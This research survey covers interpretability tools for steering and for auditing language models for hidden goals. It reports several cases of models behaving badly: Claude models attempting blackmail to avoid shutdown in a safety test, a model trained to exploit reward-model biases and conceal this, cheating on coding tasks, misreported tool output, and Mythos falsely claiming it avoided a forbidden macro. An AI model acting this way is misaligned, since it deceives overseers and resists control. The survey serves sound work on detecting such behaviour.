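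Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that assume the model has a body. The vectors typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them made a Gemma model refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts and at least 93 per cent of benign ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, the vector for vague questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that assume a body produced reminders that the model isn't human.

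By contrast, removing any one of the 11 vectors made Gemma answer at most 14 per cent of the harmful prompts it had refused, while removing a vector computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds made it answer 81 per cent. The difference was less clear in Qwen, where removing just one of the 11 vectors made it answer 74 per cent.

Joad and colleagues explain the similar effects of adding the vectors by a core of SAE features that all kinds of refusal share, alongside other features specific to a topic or style. A simplified calculation shows how this could also explain the results of removal. Suppose that c is the core, sᵢ is the part specific to one kind of refusal, all of these have length 1, and they are at right angles to one another. Then

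rᵢ = 0.71c + 0.71sᵢ

Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to what the team measured. Adding a large multiple of any of them pushes the model strongly along c. But removing one vector takes away only half of c, which may leave enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all 11 vectors mostly cancels their specific parts, so removing the average would leave less than a tenth of c. Adding vectors would not reveal this difference between a single vector and the average.

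### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods of detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features. For each one, the team generated 144 labelled training examples for the methods that needed them. They then steered the models while they followed ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score was

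3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a model can't score well by babbling about the concept. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
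| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, but it doesn't locate anything inside the model, so steering a model well doesn't by itself show that a concept was found. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference between averages did but steered less than half as well. Choosing SAE features that were better at detection didn't improve steering.

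Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, mention a known reason for this: a good detector may reflect more than the thing it detects. Suppose a concept adds c to the first of two numbers in an activation, while something unrelated adds n to both:

h = (c + n, n)

A probe can recover c perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the direction that adds the concept is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. A vector can therefore detect the right concept and still fail a steering test.

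Bad labels can also make steering look less effective than it is. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features in a Gemma SAE by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, these features steered about as well as a finetuning method from *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Well-matched features for popular topics are an easier test than the 500 concepts in *AxBench*, but the result suggests that the labels and the choice of features caused some of the SAEs' poor results.

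### Which features steer

If an SAE's features are easy to interpret, one might expect them to be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models. They scored interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of features predicted which new passages would activate them. For steering, they used the *AxBench* scores. They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's tau:

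τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

Tau was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the two measures ranked the same SAE higher in (1 + 0.298)/2, or about 65 per cent, of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for tau corresponds to agreement of 58 to 71 per cent.

The team then selected features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This at least doubled the average steering score on all three models, but tau fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With these features, an SAE's interpretability no longer helped predict how well it steered. But the study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the others.

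One likely reason for the weak relationship is that most descriptions are based on the text that activates a feature, whereas steering depends on what later parts of the model do with that feature. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both seemed to mean "green". Both were active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and both appeared to promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

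The researchers then looked at which later features each feature affected, giving more weight to connections between features that are active together. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other feature was connected to the codes that web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The second feature was also about green, but answering the first question didn't require a colour code. A single failed steering test is therefore weak evidence against a label.

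They tested the method on 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each feature most. Adding the words that each feature promoted improved the score to 0.446, and also adding the later features improved it to 0.355. This is a modest gain on a small set of deliberately difficult cases.

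The same method picked out one of several features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. This feature's connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. In a test scenario where the model was about to be shut down, amplifying this feature led the model to attempt blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. A deception vector must similarly distinguish deceiving from discussing deception, but this result is only one example.

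### Maps flexible enough to find anything

Causal abstraction is a more exact form of intervention. Researchers write down an algorithm that they think the model follows, with named intermediate variables, and look for a map φ that turns activations into those variables. They run the model on two inputs and replace one variable from the first run with its value from the second:

h(new) = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with one variable taken from φ(h₂))

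The map passes the test if the model's answers change as the algorithm predicts. This test is more demanding than adding a vector, because the values come from real inputs and the algorithm predicts a specific answer each time.

Most researchers require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that can produce it. Without some restriction on φ, then, passing the test doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

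The map can then identify the input from the activation, calculate the variable itself, and output a new activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. Suppose a model answers yes whenever an activation is above 2.5, and four prompts give activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A researcher could draw up a table in which 1 and 4 mean "the user is lying" and 2 and 3 mean "the user is honest". Whenever a swap requires a different answer, the table can supply an unused number on the side of 2.5 that produces it, so the table passes the test even if the model has no concept of lying.

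Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They gave small language models sentences to complete. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. A sufficiently flexible map matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. The flexible map did badly when the test sentences used names it hadn't been trained on.

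Whether an untrained network "contains" the name-order variable depends on which maps researchers allow. If they set limits on the maps after seeing the results, they can get the answer they want. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a steering vector, because researchers choose its layer, tokens and strength. Wu and colleagues took the sensible precaution of using half of their instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score the result.

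There is some reason beyond convenience to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. The circle of days fits this pattern because a linear map can pick out the plane that contains it. But researchers mostly search with linear tools, which makes them less likely to find nonlinear cases. Sutter and colleagues' results incline them to favour linear maps, but they say they can't formally justify the preference.

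### A stronger test

To make a convincing case for a concept, researchers would combine several interventions and fix the layer, the kind of map and the expected results in advance. Suppose they have a vector they think represents "what I am saying is false". They could copy the activation's value along that vector from a real lie into an honest answer, and vice versa, instead of adding a large multiple of the vector. This keeps the value within the model's normal range, but its combination with the rest of the activation could still be unnatural, as when steering moves an activation off a manifold.

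If the label is right, the swap should affect several behaviors that depend on falsehood, such as what the model asserts and whether it later says its answer was accurate. The J-lens swap of France for China was persuasive for a similar reason. The swap also should not affect rival concepts, so the model should still obey unrelated orders and deny false accusations.

Removing the vector should make the model worse at lying in situations that the researchers didn't use to find it. If it doesn't, they may have found only one of several vectors that affect lying, and should look for others to remove at the same time. They would also need to run the same tests with random vectors of equal length and with features that look similar, and repeat the search on a model with random weights. Tracing the vector's effects through later layers could show whether they pass through features for making false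 statements or only through features for discussing them.

Research on refusal has covered many of these steps, but in separate studies and mostly on different models. Researchers can reliably turn refusal on and off, but Arditi and colleagues' experiments do not show whether their original vector represents refusal, harm or a mixture of the two.

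## What incomplete concepts let an auditor learn about a model's goals

Even a vector that really does represent reward doesn't show by itself whose reward is involved or what the model is disposed to do about it. If an auditor finds the vector active while a model answers a question, the model may have high reward as a goal, or it may only be predicting that someone will grade its answer. It may also have just processed a text about how other models are graded, or be playing a character who wants a reward.

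To infer a goal from the concept, the auditor also needs to know how the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs. Suppose the model keeps adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor suspects this is because it believes graders like chocolate. The auditor could tell the model that graders now dislike chocolate. The model should then stop adding it if its goal is a high grade, but carry on if it adds chocolate out of habit and its knowledge of graders plays no part.

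Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar in the experiment where a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Opus gave an even number. This is better evidence of an aim than an active "reward" vector would be, because the behaviour followed the incentive. But small details of the prompt also changed the behaviour, so if Opus had an aim, it wasn't stable.

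### One vector for everyone's desperation

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined whose emotion a vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents, without claiming that the model feels anything. They had Sonnet write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who felt that emotion. To get the vector for each word, they averaged Sonnet's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, to reduce incidental differences.

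The vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The user wasn't frightened in either case, so the vector seems to have reflected the danger of the situation.

The team then used dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion. They computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the person or the assistant was speaking. A second set of vectors represented the emotion of whoever wasn't speaking, and was nearly perpendicular to the first. The results were much the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant. Sonnet therefore represents the current speaker's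 emotion separately from the other speaker's, but the team found no emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, the character that Claude plays in conversations.

In one version of the blackmail scenario, a standard safety test, an AI called Alex reads in a company's emails that an executive, Kyle, is about to restrict it and is having an affair. The "desperate" vector's activation rose sharply when Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair private. It was also high when Alex decided to threaten him. An auditor who looked only at the activation couldn't tell whether the desperation was Kyle's or Alex's.

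The vector still affected what Alex did. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding it made blackmail considerably more common and subtracting it made blackmail rarer, while the "calm" vector had the opposite effects. (They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.) When they subtracted a lot of "calm", Alex often told the whole company about the affair. This threw away its leverage over Kyle, which would be an odd choice for a model coolly pursuing its own survival. Desperation is not a goal, and the vectors seem to influence how extreme Alex's response is without showing what Alex is trying to achieve.

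Emotion vectors were more informative about simple preferences. The team asked Sonnet to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. The activity of the "blissful" vector while Sonnet read about an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with that score, and for "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that Sonnet had chosen half the time against some alternative would then win about 77 per cent of the time:

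1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77

The team also searched for a vector that would show a character's lasting emotional state, even when the conversation was about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or had no occasion to mention their emotions. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. If Sonnet does track a lasting state, the model may retrieve that state from earlier tokens only when needed. A lasting goal could work the same way, in which case an auditor who examined the wrong tokens would miss it.

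### Signals that depend on the model's own preferences

The J-lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, has revealed signals more specific to the Assistant. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply for it with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. It was much weaker when the reply began with Sonnet's preferred option, with a factual error or with a choice that was wrong for some other person. It was also much weaker in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

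Sonnet's output didn't include this objection. In 88 per cent of cases it then wrote an argument for the option it had been given, so a reader of the transcript would have inferred the opposite of its preference.

When Sonnet played one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a cynic, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its reply, but they didn't when it answered as Claude. This could help an auditor tell a model that is playing a schemer from one that is actually scheming, although a model can do harm in either case. A preference between two options is also much simpler than a hidden goal, and the researchers had asked for the preference beforehand.

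### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and tested whether teams of auditors could find it. Some auditors could only talk to the model, while others could also look inside it. The model has since become a standard test for auditing tools, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

The model was first trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

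An auditor could notice the chocolate and still miss the model's goal, which is to do whatever reward models score highly. The five biases that the second stage left out can help test for that goal. A model that had only picked up 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on those five, but a model with the general goal should, because it has learned from text that reward models score them highly.

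Early successes in auditing this model depended heavily on access to its training data. Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents audit it using SAEs. The agents could succeed when the SAE had been trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE acted as an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor of a real model may not know which documents matter, or there may be no such documents to find.

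### "Reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the same kind of model at the start of its replies. They used neutral questions (such as "What is 17 times 23?"), requests that invited one of the trained behaviours (such as asking for a banana bread recipe), and questions about the model itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the 25 highest-ranked words in the layers where the lens works best.

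Both words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often on those that invited a trained behaviour. In a comparison model without the hidden goal, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the hidden goal.

This result is impressive because the question was about multiplication, and neither the prompt nor the answer concerned rewards. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have seen them among more common entries such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and would have needed the comparison model to notice that they were unusual. Few auditors of real models will have a version they know to be free of hidden goals.

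The words "reward" and "bias" could also reflect the model's knowledge rather than its goals, because its training included a great deal of text about biased reward models. The best comparison would be with a model trained on text about the Oxford study but not trained to act on it.

### Reading about cheating and learning to cheat

Gurnee and colleagues had a comparison of this kind for another model, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in coding tasks. They examined it at four points:

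| Version of the model | What it had been through | Words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Neither the documents nor the coding training | Almost none |
| Documents only | Reading about ways to cheat | Many |
| After coding training | Learning to cheat, and misbehaving more widely | Most |
| After safety training | Learning to behave well in chat | Fewer, but still present |

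The test used 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers. The researchers looked for deception-related words among the top ten at three points near the start of the reply. The signal was clearest when they made the reply begin with "I", which they suggest may mean the disposition is tied to the model's identity.

The second row shows a problem with inferring goals from words. The model in that row had read about cheating but hadn't yet had the training that taught it to cheat. The documents may already have given it some disposition to deceive, or they may only have made deception a likely topic whenever it wrote code. In the second case, an auditor who inferred that the model aimed to deceive would have been wrong. Comparing versions of the model is more useful than finding the words in one version, because the signal grew as the model learned to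 cheat and shrank after safety training.

The words were also absent at every stage when the request didn't involve code, so an auditor who used the J-lens only on ordinary conversations would have missed them. The model's misbehaviour was specific to coding, and after safety training it seemed well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

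Gurnee and colleagues used the blackmail scenario to test how far Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising a test. Early in the prompt, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Then, as Sonnet read about the affair, it showed "leverage", "scandal" and the first half of "blackmail". When Sonnet read that it would be shut down that day, "threat" and "survival" appeared.

In all 180 runs, across six versions of the scenario, Sonnet then declined to blackmail anyone. Its activations contained the concepts needed for blackmail because it had understood its situation, and an auditor who took the concept "leverage" as evidence of a plan would have wrongly predicted blackmail.

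Next, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for about 30 words and word fragments related to artificial scenarios, including "fictional", "simulation" and "testing". The share of runs in which Sonnet stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent), up from none. In most runs it still refused, but now gave the reason that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

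This suggests that recognising the test accounted for some of Sonnet's good behaviour but not most of it. The conclusion assumes that the removed words, which included "fake", "sham" and "dummy", meant what the researchers thought they meant. In an audit of Opus 4.6, "fake" appeared when the model was inventing a software flaw that it would claim to have found. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 recognised that some search results were fabricated. Removing "fake" might therefore have weakened Sonnet's sense that a threat was dishonest, as well as its suspicion of the scenario. The researchers chose words that they thought clearly referred to the scenario's artificiality, and the steep fall in stated suspicion supports their choice, but it would help to run the test again after leaving the ambiguous words off the list.

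### Natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. The audit had found that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one case, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to run some code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy.

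Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave the misreported answer. Before that, they indicated that Opus had already worked out 491 for itself. The researchers checked this conclusion by tracing which SAE features had contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, computed before Opus used the tool, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

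The J-lens reading of a similar case was harder to interpret. "Hiding" appeared while Opus was calling the tool, before the wrong result came back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. So "hiding" seems to have come from Opus's instructions rather than from an aim of its own, and an auditor can learn as much from when a word for bad intentions appears as from the word itself.

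In another case, the NLA evidence pointed towards a real attempt to mislead. Anthropic had told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a training task without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions characterized the false line as a way to mislead a grader, although Mythos hadn't written about misleading a grader in its reasoning. The suspicious line was already visible in the program, and the descriptions offered an explanation for it. An investigator in that position needs only enough evidence to choose between a few explanations, not a complete list of the model's concepts. Lindsey describes a growing number of investigations that depend on this kind of question.

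Anthropic also used NLAs to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested. For each transcript, the researchers used NLAs to describe activations at 50 random tokens of Opus's responses, and another model checked each description for signs that Opus thought it was in a test. They counted the transcript as aware if any description showed such signs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that this was true of 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent from a popular set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent from real conversations. Opus never stated the suspicion in the destructive-coding test.

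Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe what Opus actually believed, so they checked whether this measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the tests more realistic. It rose when they steered Opus towards the concept of being tested and fell when they steered it away. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Opus believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

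The method wrongly flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing tests, and the method didn't distinguish that topic from a belief Opus held about its own situation. In the blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of what Opus had written. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and descriptions right next to the stated suspicion often didn't mention it. If only one token in a hundred reveals a suspicion, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

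### An automated search for the hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model that pleases its graders. This time the auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the model and use tools. The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that didn't mention the Oxford study, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study.

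The agent won if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited known biases in reward models. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA then described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

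This is a clear advance, since the agents found the goal without first finding the documents behind it. A single audit would still miss the goal at least 85 per cent of the time. If each audit had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, ten audits would find the goal at least once about 80 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). But the ten reports might name ten different goals. To decide which to believe, an auditor would need to know how often the agent reports a hidden goal in a model that has none.

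The test was also easier than a real audit, in which someone looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers applied the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The text from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often included individual habits but never mentioned reward models.

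The scoring also rewarded finding that the model knew chocolate exploits a bias, which doesn't show that the model added chocolate in order to exploit it. In this case, that motive can be inferred from how the researchers trained the model. An auditor who didn't know a model's training history would have to show the motive through the model's behaviour.

Access to more data didn't always help either. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access expected bad behaviour to come from the later stages of training, so they searched mostly the data from those stages.

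### Comparing a finetuned model with its original

An auditor who has both a finetuned model and the model it came from can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compared such pairs one neuron at a time, using models with backdoors, models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated outputs. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the models' weights. They also found that finetuning mostly reuses what neurons already did, so descriptions of the original neurons should remain useful.

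*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model with a group of other models instead. The method removes the part of each activation that a shared set of features can explain, then trains an SAE on the rest. In the test, small finetunes gave a Mistral and a Qwen model three hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert and arguing for Ptolemy's theory that planets move on epicycles. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first.

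A perfect score is less surprising given how the method worked. It ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on ordinary ones, so someone already had to know which transcripts showed it. Those transcripts also contained the advertising, and the feature's strongest examples mentioned the mousse by name. A person reading the same transcripts would have identified the mousse too. The result shows that the method can isolate something new in a model, but not that it can find an aim the model isn't currently acting on.

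### How far planted goals resemble goals that arise in training

Researchers plant goals in models so that they know the right answer. They usually do this with narrow training, which may make a goal unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary considerably with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would also help with ones that arise on their own.

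The model that pleases its graders was trained on many documents that named its goal and explained it in English, which probably makes the goal easier to find with tools that produce words. A goal that emerged from millions of rewarded actions might never have had a name. It might also be a mixture of, for example, wanting to finish tasks, avoiding certain kinds of failure and imitating people who cut corners, in which case an auditor would have no single root cause to report.

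The model that learned to cheat at coding is somewhat more realistic, because it learned this through reinforcement learning in the environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. But it had first read documents about how to cheat, and those documents alone produced much of the J-lens signal. The behaviour of production models such as Opus 4.6 arose in ordinary training, but nobody knows all of their goals, so nobody can calculate how many an audit missed.

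Researchers could narrow the gap between test models and real ones by planting goals with documents, with examples of behaviour, and with rewards alone, with no description of the goal anywhere. If a tool succeeded much less often when goals were planted with rewards alone, its results on the usual test models would be a poor guide to its performance on real ones.

### A finding and a clean result

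An auditor can establish some things with incomplete concepts. When early versions of Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered English questions in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers then looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language, and they found some. They could check these examples without relying on the descriptions, so the finding holds even if the descriptions were wrong in several details or the NLA missed other things about Opus.

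A clean result is different, because it depends on everything the tool might have missed. Suppose that 10 per cent of models of some kind have a hidden goal, and that a tool catches 60 per cent of those goals and never raises a false alarm. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Has a hidden goal | Has no hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds a goal | 60 | 0 |
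| The tool finds nothing | 40 | 900 |

Every model in the first row has a hidden goal. In the second row, the share that has one is

40 / (40 + 900) ≈ 4.3%

So a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, which is useful but far from showing that the model has no hidden goal. If the tool caught 15 per cent of hidden goals, close to the best rate in the NLA benchmark, a clean result would lower the chance only to 8.6 per cent.

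False alarms mainly weaken positive findings. If the tool also flagged 5 per cent of the 900 models without a hidden goal, it would raise 45 false alarms. Only 60 of the 105 flagged models, or 57 per cent, would then have a hidden goal. The share of unflagged models with a hidden goal would hardly change, at 4.5 per cent. Since a concept can be active when a model is only reading about it, an auditor should expect some false alarms and look for independent evidence, as the researchers did with the Russian answers.

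The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. Researchers can measure it on planted goals, but real goals may be harder to catch. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might become so practised that it no longer passes through the J-space, just as Sonnet can continue a Spanish passage without relying on the word "Spanish" in that space. A model would be most practised at the behaviour that training rewarded most often. The J-lens may therefore be better at catching a model that is working out how to misbehave than one that misbehaves by habit.

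Good behaviour in tests doesn't fill this gap. Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored worse on questions testing this knowledge, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden it rather than removed it.

A clean audit is more informative when the auditor reports what the same procedure would have caught. To measure this for a coding model, researchers could plant several kinds of goals in some copies of the model, including goals with no written description, and give other copies harmless training. Auditors would then examine all the copies and the original without being told which is which. The share of planted goals they found would estimate the catch rate for those kinds of goals, and their reports on the harmlessly trained copies would show how often they raised false alarms.
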